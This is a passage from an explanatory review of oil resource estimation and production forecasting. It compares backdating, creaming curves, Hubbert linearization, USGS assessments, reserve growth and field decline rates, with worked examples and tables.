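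Whether discovery appears to keep up with output depends on which of these conventions is used. Between 1996 and 2003, explorers outside the United States found new fields holding 69 Gb, and estimates for older fields there rose by 171 Gb. The total of 240 Gb over eight years averages 30 Gb a year, slightly more than the whole world was producing. Backdating moves the 171 Gb to the decades when explorers found the older fields, which leaves less than 9 Gb a year, about a third of output. Both calculations use 2P data from the same commercial database, so the entire difference comes from backdating. The contrast is usually sharper with 1P data, because cautious first estimates leave more room for later increases.

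Backdating is better for measuring what exploration still achieves. With backdated estimates, world discoveries have fallen fairly steadily since the mid-1960s. However, the method exaggerates the fall, because the estimate for a field found in 1960 has had decades longer to grow than the estimate for one found in 2000. Sorrell and Speirs note that few people seem to recognise this. They also find it odd that Campbell and Laherrère insist on backdated 2P data while arguing that 2P estimates barely change on average. If that were so, backdating would make little difference.

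### When official figures are wrong

An old reserve figure can be checked decades later by adding what the country has produced since to what it has left. In 1983 the United Kingdom's official reserves stood at 14 Gb. By the end of 2013 the country had produced another 21.4 Gb and still had 3.1 Gb left, so Dittmar puts the true 1983 figure at about 25 Gb. His checks on Norway and Mexico, described earlier, show that Norway's figure was too low and Mexico's too high. A forecaster would have had to multiply the British figure by 1.75, the Norwegian one by more than 4 and the Mexican one by about 0.65, and no general rule would have supplied those factors at the time.

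The comparison is a little unfair to the North Sea officials, because the later totals include oil from fields found after 1983. If explorers also found oil in Mexico after 1993, the official reserves there overstated what was then known by more than the 18 Gb that Dittmar calculates.

The members of OPEC hold most of the world's reported reserves, so errors in their figures matter far more than errors elsewhere. Several of them raised their reported reserves in the 1980s while negotiating production quotas. Campbell and Laherrère regard 287 Gb of these increases as inflated, an amount equal to nearly ten years of world output at the 2007 rate. They also point out that 59 countries reported unchanged reserves in 1997. An oil-producing country's reserves stay the same only if discoveries and revisions exactly match output.

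Laherrère, Hall and Bentley (2022), in *How much oil remains for the world to produce?*, still hold this view. They consider public 1P data so misleading that nobody should use them, and they distrust part of the commercial 2P data too. They would cut about 300 Gb from the reserves of OPEC's Middle Eastern members and another 100 Gb from those of the former Soviet Union. For scale, world reserves at the end of 2007 were about 1,240 Gb. (Sorrell and Speirs label practically the same total as 1P in one place and 2P in another, so the distinction slips even in careful work.)

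The quotas gave governments a motive to exaggerate. But estimates for old giant fields have grown in most parts of the world, so some of the OPEC increase is probably real. Outsiders lack the field-by-field data to determine how much, and Sorrell and Speirs conclude that the available information narrows the range only a little.

### Extrapolating discoveries

Explorers tend to find a region's few giant fields early, so later finds should add less oil, and total discoveries should level off near the ultimately recoverable resource (URR). Most methods of estimating the URR from past discoveries rely on this pattern.

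In the simplest version of curve fitting, the forecaster plots cumulative discoveries against time, fits an S-shaped curve, and takes the level at which it flattens as the region's ultimately recoverable resource (URR). Since companies have to find oil before they can produce it, this curve should flatten sooner than the one for production. Hubbert used this method in 1962 for the lower 48 states. He calculated cumulative discoveries by adding proved reserves to cumulative production, found that they ran about ten and a half years ahead of production, and estimated a URR of 170 Gb. Twenty years later he lowered this to 162 Gb. By 2007 the United States had produced 197 Gb of crude, although that includes Alaska and the deep waters of the Gulf of Mexico.

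Hubbert's discovery curve was not backdated, but backdating has its own problem, because the whole curve rises whenever old fields grow. Nehring showed this for the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico. He used data up to 1964, corrected for future growth with one of Hubbert's formulas, and estimated a URR of 27.5 Gb. The same procedure gave 37.5 Gb with data up to 2000. The formula was reasonably accurate for recent discoveries but badly underestimated the growth of the oldest fields. Sorrell and Speirs warn against generalising too far from this result, because Nehring used 1P data and a growth formula that was nearly forty years old.

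They ran their own broader test on backdated 2P data from ten regions, mostly countries, whose names they had to withhold. They fitted each region with a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve, an asymmetric S-curve that is steepest after only 35–40% of the total. In one region at an early stage of exploration, the logistic gave a URR of 157% of the oil discovered by 2007, and the Gompertz gave 519%. The two fits were almost equally good, with R² values of 0.987 and 0.988.

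Results were much steadier for four mature regions, where the two curves never differed by more than four percentage points. But all eight estimates were between 93% and 100% of the oil that companies had already found. Taken literally, they imply no further discoveries and no growth in old fields, so both methods could be too low even though they agree closely.

### Creaming curves

A recession or a war can slow discovery without changing how much oil is underground. A creaming curve therefore plots cumulative discoveries against exploration effort instead of time. The usual measure of effort is the number of new-field wildcats, which are wells drilled in search of an unknown field. If companies halve their drilling for five years, they will find less oil, but the amount they find per well may not change much.

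The creaming curve gets its name from the idea that explorers skim off the best fields first. In Laherrère's figures for the Middle East, for example, the share of wildcats that found oil rose from 24% to 33% after 1972, but the average new field was only a fifth as large as before. Together, these changes mean that the average wildcat found a little over a quarter as much oil as it used to.

The method can also show that an estimate is too high. In 1962 the geologist Zapp estimated a URR of 590 Gb for the United States by assuming that exploratory drilling would keep finding as much oil for the same effort as it had in the past. Hubbert examined the drilling record in 1967 and found that the yield had been falling roughly exponentially.

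To get a URR, the forecaster has to decide how the curve flattens. If B is the oil found after n wildcats and U is the URR, two common choices are:

- Exponential: B = U(1 − exp(−cn))
- Hyperbola: B = Un/(a + n)

The constants c and a set how quickly discoveries come. In an imaginary region with a URR of 10 Gb, where the first 500 wells find half the oil, the exponential reaches 9.4 Gb after 2,000 wells and the hyperbola only 8 Gb. So when both curves fit the same data, the hyperbola usually implies that more oil remains to be found. In one of the ten regions that Sorrell and Speirs tested, the exponential gave a URR of 102% of discoveries to date and the hyperbola gave 141%. Both fitted well, and there is no theoretical basis for choosing between them. Laherrère writes of fitting hyperbolas but, according to Sorrell and Speirs, never states the formula or how well it fits.

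In four of the ten regions, the curve did not level off, so the method gave no estimate. Three of these regions were past their peak in discoveries. Better seismic surveys may be part of the reason, since they let companies drill fewer wells for each field they find.

The largest errors occur when exploration opens new areas. In the Paris Basin, a creaming curve based on data up to 1986 gave a URR of 15 million tonnes. Exploration of a second group of rocks then raised the estimate to 46 million tonnes by 1996. Deepwater technology similarly opened up large fields in the Gulf of Mexico that had been out of reach. Yield per unit of effort fell for decades, then recovered, and by about 2000 was close to its level of fifty years before.

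Laherrère allows for this by adding a new curve for each new phase of exploration. This describes the past well, but the method gives no way to tell whether more curves will be needed. He fitted the Middle East with two curves in 2003 and four in 2004. Assuming there won't be a further curve is reasonable for a small basin that explorers have thoroughly drilled, but much riskier for Iraq, where politics kept explorers away for long periods.

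### Hubbert linearization

Production data are easier to get than discovery data, and nobody has to revise them decades later. Hubbert linearization uses them to estimate the URR with a ruler. It starts from the logistic relation P = kQ(1 − Q/U), where P is yearly output, Q is cumulative production, U is the URR and k is the initial growth rate. Dividing both sides by Q gives:

P/Q = k − (k/U)Q

On a graph of P/Q against Q, this is a straight line that falls from k on the vertical axis to U on the horizontal axis.

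Suppose a region has produced 40 Gb in total and its output is 2.4 Gb a year, so P/Q is 6%. Some years later it has produced 80 Gb, output is 3.2 Gb a year, and P/Q has fallen to 4%. The ratio has dropped by 2 percentage points over 40 Gb. At that pace it will reach zero after another 80 Gb, so the URR is 160 Gb. Extending the line back to zero cumulative production gives a k of 8%.

The estimate is quite sensitive to the data. If output at the second date were 3.4 Gb instead of 3.2, P/Q would be 4.25% and the line would reach zero at 177 Gb. Raising that output figure by 6% therefore raises the estimate of remaining oil by 21%. In practice, analysts fit the line to many points, which reduces the effect of any one of them but doesn't help if output departs from the logistic curve.

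The estimate is particularly misleading when output is flat. Suppose a region produces exactly 1 Gb a year. When it has produced 50 Gb in total, P/Q is 2%, and ten years later it is 1.67%. The line through those two points reaches zero at 110 Gb. Repeating the calculation fifty years later, with output still at 1 Gb a year, gives 210 Gb. Whenever output is flat, the estimate is about twice the cumulative production, so the region always seems to have produced about half its oil, regardless of how much is left.

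For the United States, the method looked impressive for a long time. The points scatter widely until cumulative production reaches about 50 Gb, in the mid-1950s, and then settle close to a line that gives a URR of about 260 Gb for crude oil and NGLs together. The country had produced 227 Gb by 2007, and tight oil has since pushed production past the estimated total. US crude output never fell below about 1.8 Gb a year and rose above 3.5 Gb from 2018, so cumulative production must have passed 260 Gb by about 2022, even without counting any new NGLs. Defenders of the method can fairly reply that the line described conventional oil, but nothing in the graph indicated that another kind would add to production.

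Sorrell and Speirs applied linearization to their ten regions, and only four gave an estimate that stayed consistent as more years of data came in. In the worst case, the points formed three successive straight stretches. The first implied a URR equal to 14% of what the region had produced by 2007, the second 67% and the third 559%. An analyst working during either of the first two stretches would have seen a convincing line and predicted far too little oil. Treating onshore and offshore fields separately didn't help, since both sets of points had similar breaks.

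The estimates tend to be too low. Brandt found that production in most regions declines more slowly than it grew, which makes the points curve outwards to the right, so a straight line through the early points meets the axis too soon. The fit is also statistically flawed, because Q appears on both axes and the errors are therefore not independent of the variable that is supposed to explain P/Q. Once Q is large, P/Q can change only slowly, which makes the later points look orderly whether or not output is logistic.

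Fitting the logistic curve directly to production is no more reliable. In an Oil & Gas Journal analysis, Cavallo found that URRs from 150 to 600 Gb fitted US output up to 1961 almost equally well. The curve has three adjustable constants, and during the rising phase, changing the other two can offset a larger URR. Cavallo concludes that past production and consumption cannot be used to determine how much oil is in the ground.

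Hubbert had other evidence. He reviewed 14 independent estimates of the US total, half of which were between 145 and 200 Gb and four between 300 and 600 Gb. There was also reason to reject the lowest value, even though it fitted best, because it implied a peak in 1964, when producers still had so much idle capacity that an immediate shortage of oil was implausible.

Curve fitting does no better on world data. Sorrell and Speirs got a URR of 1,440 Gb when they fitted a logistic curve to cumulative world production, and 1,860 Gb when they fitted it to yearly output. Both estimates are too low, because companies had already found about 2,370 Gb by 2007, counting production and reported reserves. That total still exceeds both estimates after subtracting all 287 Gb of disputed increases in OPEC reserves.

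### Geological assessment

Geologists can also estimate a region's oil without extrapolating a trend. An old method multiplies the volume of sediment in a basin by the yield per unit volume of a similar basin that companies have already drilled. Yields vary by a factor of 200, so choosing the wrong basin for comparison can make the estimate badly wrong. Hubbert thought that nobody could estimate the oil in an undrilled area to within several orders of magnitude.

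The US Geological Survey (USGS) has developed a much more elaborate procedure. Its *World Petroleum Assessment 2000* took 41 geoscientists five years. According to Sorrell and Speirs, the team divided the world into 937 geological provinces and studied 128 of them outside the United States, taking the US figures from earlier surveys. The geologists split these provinces into assessment units with similar rocks and exploration histories. For each unit, they estimated the lowest, most likely and highest number of undiscovered fields, and a range of field sizes. A computer then repeatedly drew numbers and sizes at random from these ranges and added up the results.

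This gives a spread of possible totals instead of a single value. For undiscovered oil outside the United States, the mean was 649 Gb, with a 95% chance of at least 334 Gb and a 5% chance of more than 1,107 Gb. The complete estimate for oil and NGLs, as of January 1996, had four parts:

| Component | Gb |
| --- | --- |
| Cumulative production | 717 |
| Remaining 2P reserves | 959 |
| Future reserve growth | 730 |
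| Undiscovered | 939 |
| URR | 3,345 |

The assessment covered oil that companies could add to reserves by 2025. To find all 939 Gb in that time, they would have had to discover about 31 Gb a year, compared with 14 Gb a year in the decade before. By the end of 2003, 27% of the way through the period, they had found 69 Gb outside the United States, less than 11% of the mean estimate for that area. At a steady pace, they would have found about 173 Gb.

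Defenders of the USGS assessment reply that Iraq, Iran and Libya restricted access, that low prices in the late 1990s discouraged drilling, and that the 69 Gb will grow as companies learn more about the new fields. They also argue that the USGS estimated how much oil explorers could find, not how much they would. This last point is correct, but it makes the assessment hard to test, since any shortfall can be attributed to politics or prices. Forecasters also can't put the USGS total into a production curve and assume that the oil will be available on schedule.

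Estimates for remote areas are the least stable. The USGS first gave a mean of 47 Gb of oil for the East Greenland Rift, then cut it to 8.9 Gb in 2007. Estimates vary even for well-explored basins. When Ahlbrandt and Klett compared seven assessment methods, the estimates of undiscovered oil and gas in Libya's Sirte Basin ranged from 10 to 48 Gb of oil equivalent.

### How much old fields grow

Reserve growth makes up more than a fifth of the USGS total and is the part critics attack most. In the United States, it supplied 89% of the additions to proved reserves between 1978 and 1990. On average, the estimate for an 80-year-old American onshore field is nearly seven times the original estimate.

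Laherrère argues that most of this growth is an accounting effect. US companies start with cautious 1P figures, and the estimates rise as probable oil becomes proved. With 2P figures, he says, some fields should go up and others down, so average growth should be close to zero. This follows if a 2P figure really has a 50% chance of being too low.

The data Sorrell and Speirs collected don't support his view. The 2P estimates for 186 giant fields outside the United States rose by 26% between 1981 and 1996, at least as much as the US pattern predicted. From 1996 to 2003, 2P estimates outside the United States grew by 171 Gb, or 28% of the growth the USGS expected by 2025, which was almost exactly on schedule. Drew, who studied how companies estimate their reserves, explained the growth by writing that they keep an optimistic set of books for shareholders, a cautious one for banks and a middling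 one for their engineers, and that all three turn out to be too low.

Laherrère's side still has reason to question the quality of the data. Stark and Chew counted 465 Gb of growth in the same commercial database between 1995 and 2003, but classed only 175 Gb of it as reserve growth in the usual sense. The other 290 Gb came from new and revised data, such as data on fields the database had previously left out. The largest increases were in the Middle East, where the figures are hardest to check.

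Better recovery is a separate source of growth. On average, companies extract about 35% of the oil in a reservoir. The IEA estimated in 2008 that enhanced recovery (injecting steam, gas or chemicals to move more of the oil) could raise this to around 50% and add 1,200 Gb, or about 80 Gb per percentage point. But the agency expected this to take much more than two decades, with enhanced recovery adding only 24 Gb by 2030.

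Evidence from individual fields is mixed. In the Permian Basin, most of the growth that Nehring recorded came from a few large old fields where companies had used enhanced recovery. At the Forties field in the North Sea, similar techniques raised output for a while after 1986, but they seem to have brought the same oil out sooner without changing the URR much.

None of these figures shows how much of the world's reserve growth comes from cautious reporting and how much from better recovery. Caution probably explains much of the sevenfold growth in the United States, because that figure starts from 1P estimates. It can explain the 26% rise in supposedly central estimates only if engineers are cautious too, as Drew believed. Leaving out future growth, as Campbell and Laherrère did, is hard to defend. The USGS figure of 730 Gb is also weakly supported, since the agency applied one American growth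 formula to every field in the world and called the result preliminary.

### World estimates side by side

Since 1942, geologists and companies have published about a hundred estimates of the world's ultimately recoverable resources (URR) of oil. Many of the differences between them come from what each one includes.

| Estimate | URR (Gb) | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campbell and Laherrère, 1998 | 1,800 | Conventional oil, with no allowance for future reserve growth |
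| Campbell and Heapes, 2008 | 1,900 | Conventional oil without heavy, polar or deepwater oil, or NGLs from gas plants |
| USGS, 2000 | 3,021 | Conventional oil, with reserve growth and discoveries up to 2025 |
| USGS, 2000 | 3,345 | The same, plus NGLs |
| IEA, 2008 | 3,577 | Update of the USGS total, with NGLs |
| Aguilera and colleagues, 2009 | 4,233 | Oil and NGLs, including provinces that the USGS left out |
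| Laherrère and colleagues, 2022 | 2,500 | Conventional oil |
| Laherrère and colleagues, 2022 | 5,000 | All liquids |

The highest of the older estimates is the most speculative. Aguilera and colleagues extrapolated from the provinces that the USGS had studied to several hundred that it had not. They then assumed that undiscovered fields will grow beyond their estimated size, in some cases by half. Sorrell and Speirs know of no one else who has done this. The growth formulas come from old fields whose size was first estimated conservatively, whereas geologists' estimates for undiscovered fields already allow for modern technology.

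Two disputes explain most of the gap between Campbell and Laherrère's low estimate of 1,800 Gb and the USGS estimate of 3,021 Gb. The USGS figure includes 688 Gb of reserve growth in oil, and Laherrère and colleagues would now remove 300 Gb from Middle Eastern reserves. Subtracting both from the USGS figure leaves about 2,030 Gb, which closes about four-fifths of the gap. The comparison is rough because the 300 Gb cut applies to more recent data. Narrower definitions and lower expectations for exploration could account for the rest.

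The 2022 estimates come from Hubbert linearization, so they share its problems. According to Dittmar, world conventional output was nearly flat from 2005 to 2014, and on a plateau the URR estimated from the line tends towards twice the cumulative production, whatever the true URR. The 2,500 Gb estimate may still be about right, but the straightness of the line is weak evidence for it.

Laherrère's 2022 estimate of how much oil the world will ever produce is 700 Gb higher than the one he and Campbell made in 1998. At Dittmar's rate of about 72 mb/d, the world would have produced roughly 630 Gb of conventional oil in the 24 years between the two estimates. If they cover similar kinds of oil, Laherrère's estimate of the oil still to be produced rose by about 70 Gb over that period.

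## From regional curves to a world plateau and decline

A single logistic curve fitted to world output gives a URR smaller than the amount of oil that companies have already found. Most resource-based forecasters therefore divide the world into parts and add up the results. A typical forecast has five steps:

1. Choose the regions, which can be groups of countries, single countries or even single fields.
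2. Give each region a URR and a curve that spreads it over time.
3. Set the output of the Persian Gulf producers by a separate rule, because their governments hold it below what the fields could deliver.
4. Add tight oil, oil sands, NGLs and the other liquids.
5. Sum everything year by year.

The size of the regions affects the shape of the world curve even when the rule and the amount of oil stay the same. Brandt illustrates this with a forecast that EIA analysts made in 2000 for the world as a whole. They let output grow by 2% a year until the remaining oil equalled ten years of output, and then kept that ratio fixed. If 100 Gb remain and output is 10 Gb, 90 Gb remain the next year, so output drops to 9 Gb, and the year after that to 8.1 Gb. World output therefore switches almost at once from growing by 2% to falling by 10% a year. Brandt then divides the same amount of oil among ten regions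 of different sizes, each following the same rule. They peak at different times, so the top of the world curve is much blunter.

### Why a sum of peaks makes a plateau

Suppose the world consists of three regions, each with a URR of 100 Gb. Cumulative production in each region follows a logistic curve with an initial growth rate k of 10% a year, and annual production peaks in 1980, 2000 and 2020 respectively. Since annual production peaks at kU/4, where U is the URR, each region reaches 2.5 Gb a year. Each produces 1.97 Gb a year ten years before or after its peak, and 1.05 Gb a year twenty years before or after.

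| Year | Region peaking in 1980 | Region peaking in 2000 | Region peaking in 2020 | Total | One region with 300 Gb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1980 | 2.50 | 1.05 | 0.18 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 1990 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0.45 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 2000 | 1.05 | 2.50 | 1.05 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| 2010 | 0.45 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 2020 | 0.18 | 1.05 | 2.50 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 2030 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 1.97 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

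(All figures are in Gb a year.)

The total stays within 5% of its maximum for twenty years, from 1990 to 2010. A single region with all 300 Gb and the same k would peak at 7.5 Gb a year and stay within 5% of that for only about nine years.

The total is so flat because growth in the younger regions makes up for most of the decline in the older ones. Between 2000 and 2010, output in the oldest region falls by 8% a year, but the total falls by only 0.5% a year. Once no young region is left, the total falls faster, by 4% a year in the 2020s and 6.6% a year in the 2030s. World output can therefore plateau while output in many countries falls steeply, and this can happen without any quota or slump in demand.

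The shape of the total depends on when the regions peak. If the three regions peak only ten years apart, the total reaches 6.4 Gb a year and looks much more like a single bell. If they peak forty years apart, the total has three separate humps and swings between 2.1 and 2.9 Gb a year around them.

The regional curves don't have to be symmetric either. *Introduction to population dynamics and resource exploitation* (Canuto and Mazza, 2019) describes a variant that adds an exponent n to the logistic equation, giving P = (k/n)Q(1 − (Q/U)ⁿ). With n = 1 this is the ordinary logistic. With n = 0.5 output rises faster than it falls and peaks when 44% of the URR has been produced, and with n = 2 it falls faster than it rises and peaks at 58%.

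### Countries before and after the half-way point

The best-known world forecasts of this type treat each country separately. Campbell and Laherrère published one in 1995, using a private database of individual fields, and their 1998 forecast continued this work. According to Brandt, the forecaster estimates each country's URR from the database, adjusts it by judgement and adds an allowance for undiscovered oil. The forecaster then assumes that countries that have produced more than half of their URR will keep declining at their present rate.

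In a country that has produced less than half of its URR, output rises until the half-way point. Output then falls each year by the depletion rate at that point, which is a year's output divided by the oil that remains. For example, a country with a URR of 10 Gb that reaches the half-way point with an output of 0.25 Gb a year has 5 Gb left, so its depletion rate is 5%. The next year it has 4.75 Gb left and produces 5% less, or 0.2375 Gb, which is again 5% of what remains. The rate stays the same every year, so output from the half-way point on adds up to 0.25/0.05 = 5 Gb, the amount that was left.

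This rule ensures that a country that has not yet passed the half-way point never produces more than its URR. It does not guarantee this for countries already past that point, because their present decline rate may not match their depletion rate.

Campbell treats the Persian Gulf countries as swing producers, which supply the difference between world demand and what other countries produce. If demand is 80 mb/d and other countries produce 60, the Gulf provides 20. If output falls elsewhere or demand grows, the Gulf countries reach their own half-way points sooner. After that, no other country can fill the gap. The date of the world peak therefore depends partly on how fast demand grows, although the forecast starts from the amount of oil in the ground.

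These forecasts rely on private data and on Campbell's judgement, so outsiders can't reproduce them. Brandt cites the oil analyst Michael Lynch, who points out that Campbell also raised his estimate of world URR from 1,575 Gb in 1989 to 1,950 Gb in 2002.

*Forecasting the limits to the availability and diversity of global conventional oil supply* (Hallock, Wu and colleagues, 2014) uses a more transparent model, first published in 2004. It covers 46 nations that produced 99% of the world's crude in 2001, and each nation goes through up to three phases. At first, output rises to meet the nation's own demand and help supply importers. When cumulative production comes within five percentage points of the threshold for decline, a smoothing formula rounds off the peak. After that, output falls at the depletion rate, as in Campbell's method. The Gulf producers follow the same rule as other nations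 and have no swing role.

Hallock and colleagues didn't try to choose the right inputs in advance. They varied four settings and ran all 36 combinations.

| Setting | Values |
| --- | --- |
| World URR | about 1,900, 2,900 or 3,900 Gb |
| Growth in world demand | about 1.5% or 3% a year |
| Share of URR produced when decline begins | 50% or 60% |
| Fastest growth allowed in a nation's output | 5%, 7.5% or 15% a year |

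Suppose output in the imaginary country above keeps growing by 5% a year after the half-way point and starts to decline only when 60% of the URR is gone. The country produces the extra 1 Gb in less than four years. By then output has reached 0.3 Gb a year with 4 Gb left, a depletion rate of 7.5%. The higher threshold for decline postpones the peak by a few years, but output then falls one and a half times as fast as it would have from the half-way point.

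The URR has by far the largest effect on the date of the world peak. In the original runs, the peak came between 2004 and 2053, and only the highest URR gave dates after 2037. Each additional 100 Gb of URR delayed the peak by less than two years, and no other setting moved it by more than ten years.

For the 2014 paper, Hallock and colleagues repeated the runs with two definitions of conventional oil. The narrower one excludes heavy oil, oil from water deeper than 500 metres and most polar oil. The broader one includes all oil from well-defined reservoirs, whatever its density or depth, which added 5.1 mb/d to output in 2008. Both sets of runs seem to use the same three URRs, although the lowest comes from Aleklett and Campbell, who used the narrower definition. If so, the runs that combine the lowest URR with the broader definition include the output of deepwater fields but not all of their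 recoverable oil, which makes the peak too early.

### Several cycles in one country

Laherrère also models countries that have more than one peak by adding up several logistic curves. According to Brandt, Laherrère argues that almost every country needs at most four curves, and that each peak in output follows a peak in discovery after a constant delay. Laherrère gives two examples, which isn't much support for such a general claim.

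The method is useful for forecasting because of its link to discovery. If explorers made a second wave of discoveries ten years ago, that is good reason to expect a second wave of output. Without that evidence, adding cycles mostly improves the fit to the past. Each logistic curve has three constants, so four curves have twelve, enough to reproduce a very irregular history. In Mohr and Evans's alternative, a disruption interrupts a bell curve, which later resumes where it left off. By Brandt's count, the interruptions in one of their models add between 11 and 16 constants.

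Lynch, like Deming, objects that a forecaster who can't tell whether a peak is the last one can't predict the decline either. Discovery data only partly solve this problem. They can show that another production cycle is coming if companies have already found the oil, but not if the cycle depends on a new method of extraction. The San Joaquin Valley's second peak, for example, did not come from a new wave of discoveries.

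### Building a country from its fields

Forecasters can avoid choosing a curve for a whole country if they have data on every field. Norway and the United Kingdom publish such data, which *Forecasting future oil production in Norway and the UK* (Fiévet, Forró and colleagues, 2014) uses to model each field separately.

They first identified the fields that were declining in a regular way. These made up more than 80% of the fields in both countries and had produced 94% of Norway's oil and 71% of the UK's. To each they fitted a stretched exponential:

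f(t) = f₀ exp(−(t/τ)^β)

Here f₀ is output at the start of the decline, τ sets the timescale and β sets the shape. With β = 1, output falls by the same percentage every year. With a smaller β, the decline is steep at first and then slows. For Norway's Oseberg field, the fitted values were β = 0.66 and τ = 55 months. On that curve, output falls by 31% in the first year of decline, 13% in the sixth and 10% in the eleventh.

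Fiévet and colleagues then tested each field's curve against its past production. For every month since the decline began, they extrapolated from the data up to that month and compared the result with the field's later production. If the extrapolations had been 10% too high on average, they lowered the new forecast by 10%. Such corrections can be unreliable for a single field. At Oseberg, the extrapolation was as much as 70% too high in 1999 and about as much too low in 2002, and it stayed within 20% only from 2004.

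New fields required a separate model. Fiévet and colleagues assumed that explorers are more likely to find large fields than small ones. They counted any field with more than 50 million barrels as a giant, a tenth of the usual threshold. They estimated that the UK had found 99 of its 100 giants and 162 of about 208 smaller fields, while Norway had found 52 of about 56 giants but only 24 of about 88 smaller fields. They then simulated the remaining discoveries 1,000 times and added the average output to that of the existing fields.

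Up to 2030, the field model gave 45% more oil for Norway and 66% more for the UK than extrapolating each country's total output, which they treat as the standard Hubbert approach. When they repeated this with data up to 2008, the field model came within about 2% of Norway's actual output from 2008 to 2014 and 5% of the UK's. Extrapolating total output was 19% too low for Norway and 16% too low for the UK.

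Part of the difference is arithmetic. Suppose a country has two fields that each produce 100,000 barrels a day, and output falls by 20% a year in one and 5% in the other. Total output initially falls by 12.5% a year, and extrapolating that rate gives 53,000 barrels a day after ten years. The two fields would actually produce 71,000, a third more, because most of the remaining output would come from the slower-declining field.

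The comparison is somewhat unfair to Hubbert, who constrained his curve with a separate estimate of the URR. The extrapolation of total output seems to have had no such constraint, and adding six years of data raised its forecast of Norway's production from 2014 to 2030 about fivefold. The field model's forecast rose by only a tenth. Fiévet and colleagues also assume that errors in different fields are independent and mostly cancel out. Their test ended before the 2014 oil price crash, when forecasts for many fields would be most likely to be wrong at the same time.

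This is hard to extend to the whole world because few governments publish output by field. Consultants build similar models from private data. Brandt reports that Michael Smith of EnergyFiles, for example, assumes that fields that have not yet peaked will decline by 5% a year onshore and 15% offshore. But these models disagree about the world peak. Smith and PFC Energy predict an early peak, while Cambridge Energy Research Associates is much more optimistic. Modelers with detailed field data can evidently still make quite different assumptions.

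### How fast fields decline

The best evidence on decline rates is the IEA's *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates*, from September 2025. It analysed about 15,000 oil and gas fields, using data from the consultancy Rystad Energy. Around 6,500 of them were oil fields past their peak. The IEA left out fields that had unreliable records or that wars had disrupted for years.

The IEA calculated each field's average yearly decline since its peak and weighted the fields by cumulative production. The average for conventional crude was 5.6% a year. These are observed rates, so they include the effect of companies' spending to slow the decline.

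| Fields | Average since peak | From peak to 85% of peak | From 85% to 50% | Below 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All conventional crude | 5.6 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Supergiant (over 5 Gb) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Small (under 0.1 Gb) | 11.6 | 14.0 | 18.6 | 12.8 |
| Onshore | 4.2 | 3.6 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Shallow offshore | 8.5 | 8.0 | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| Deep offshore | 10.3 | 10.2 | 16.2 | 12.5 |
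| Middle East | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Europe | 9.7 | 8.1 | 14.7 | 10.5 |

(All figures are percentages a year.)

At these average rates, a small field loses half its output in less than six years and a supergiant in about 25. Large fields tend to have higher natural pressure. Companies also develop them in stages and can justify spending more on them. Offshore, companies drill fewer wells and produce from them quickly to recover their costs. Repairing or adding wells later often requires a rig, which can cost more than the extra oil is worth.

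The low average for the Middle East is almost the same as the region's rate for the earliest stage of decline, which suggests that most of the weight in the average comes from fields still producing at least 85% of their peak. Supergiants decline up to five times as fast in the later stages, and the IEA considers it very uncertain when the OPEC members' largest fields will reach those stages.

About 80% of the world's oil in 2024 came from fields past their peak, and another 10% came from new fields whose output was still rising. The rest came from what the IEA calls legacy fields, which started before 2015 but have not yet peaked, mostly because of OPEC quotas and other constraints above ground. The decline rates exclude legacy fields, which include several of the supergiants in the Middle East and Russia.

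Average decline has also accelerated, from about 4.5% a year in the early 1990s to 5% in the early 2000s and 5.6% since 2015. The IEA attributes this mainly to the growing share of small offshore fields. Companies also use techniques such as water injection earlier in a field's life, which can bring output forward and steepen the later decline.

Investment can even give a field a second peak. At Takula, off Angola, output peaked at 120,000 barrels a day in 1987 and began to fall. Extrapolating that decline would have badly underestimated later output, because operators then injected water to push out more oil. Output reached 170,000 barrels a day in the 1990s before declining by about 7% a year.

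### Why regions decline more slowly than fields

A region's output comes from new fields as well as old ones. In a hypothetical region, companies open one new field every year, and each field's output falls by 10% a year from the start. If all the fields are the same size, total output settles at ten times that of a new field, even though every field is declining. If each new field is 5% smaller than the last, total output eventually falls by 5% a year. The region declines at the full 10% only if companies stop opening new fields.

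Actual decline rates show the same pattern. European fields decline by 9.7% a year on average, while total output in Western Europe fell by about 6.2% a year between 2002 and 2014, on Dittmar's figures. North American fields decline by 8.3% a year, but US conventional output fell by only 1.9% a year, from 8.6 mb/d in 1980 to 4.5 mb/d in 2014, because companies kept opening fields in Alaska and the Gulf of Mexico. Brandt found a median decline of 2.6% a year across 74 regions past their peak, which also fits the pattern.

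Worldwide, new fields can completely offset the decline in existing ones, as they did from 2005 to 2014, when conventional output stayed near 72 mb/d. If 80% of that output came from fields declining by 5.6% a year, companies had to add about 3.2 mb/d of new output every year to keep the total level. This figure is rough because it applies a share from 2024 to output from a decade earlier.

The North Sea had few new fields to slow its decline. Norway's conventional output fell from 2.95 mb/d in 2004 to 1.57 mb/d in 2014, or 6.1% a year, despite high prices for most of that time. Dittmar forecast that Norway would produce 1.02 mb/d in 2020, but he left out the Johan Sverdrup field, discovered in 2011, which he mentions might add 0.55 mb/d from 2019. That one field could have raised his 2020 figure by more than half.

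### One rule of decline for every region

Dittmar distrusts official reserves and doesn't start from a URR at all. He assumes that every region has a plateau, then five years of decline at 3% a year, and then a decline of 6% a year. He calls this a universal decline function and says that it accurately describes Western Europe, Mexico and Indonesia, the three cases he used to develop it. Applying the rule from the last year of each plateau gives a less tidy result:

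| Region | Last plateau year | Plateau (mb/d) | 2014 output by the rule | Actual 2014 output | Actual average decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western Europe | 2002 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.87 | 6.2% a year |
| Mexico | 2006 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.8% a year |
| Indonesia | 1999 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 4.2% a year |

The rule is close for Mexico, about 20% too high for Western Europe and 12% too low for Indonesia. That is fairly accurate for such a simple rule, but the three regions were chosen because they were already declining, so they can't show that it holds everywhere.

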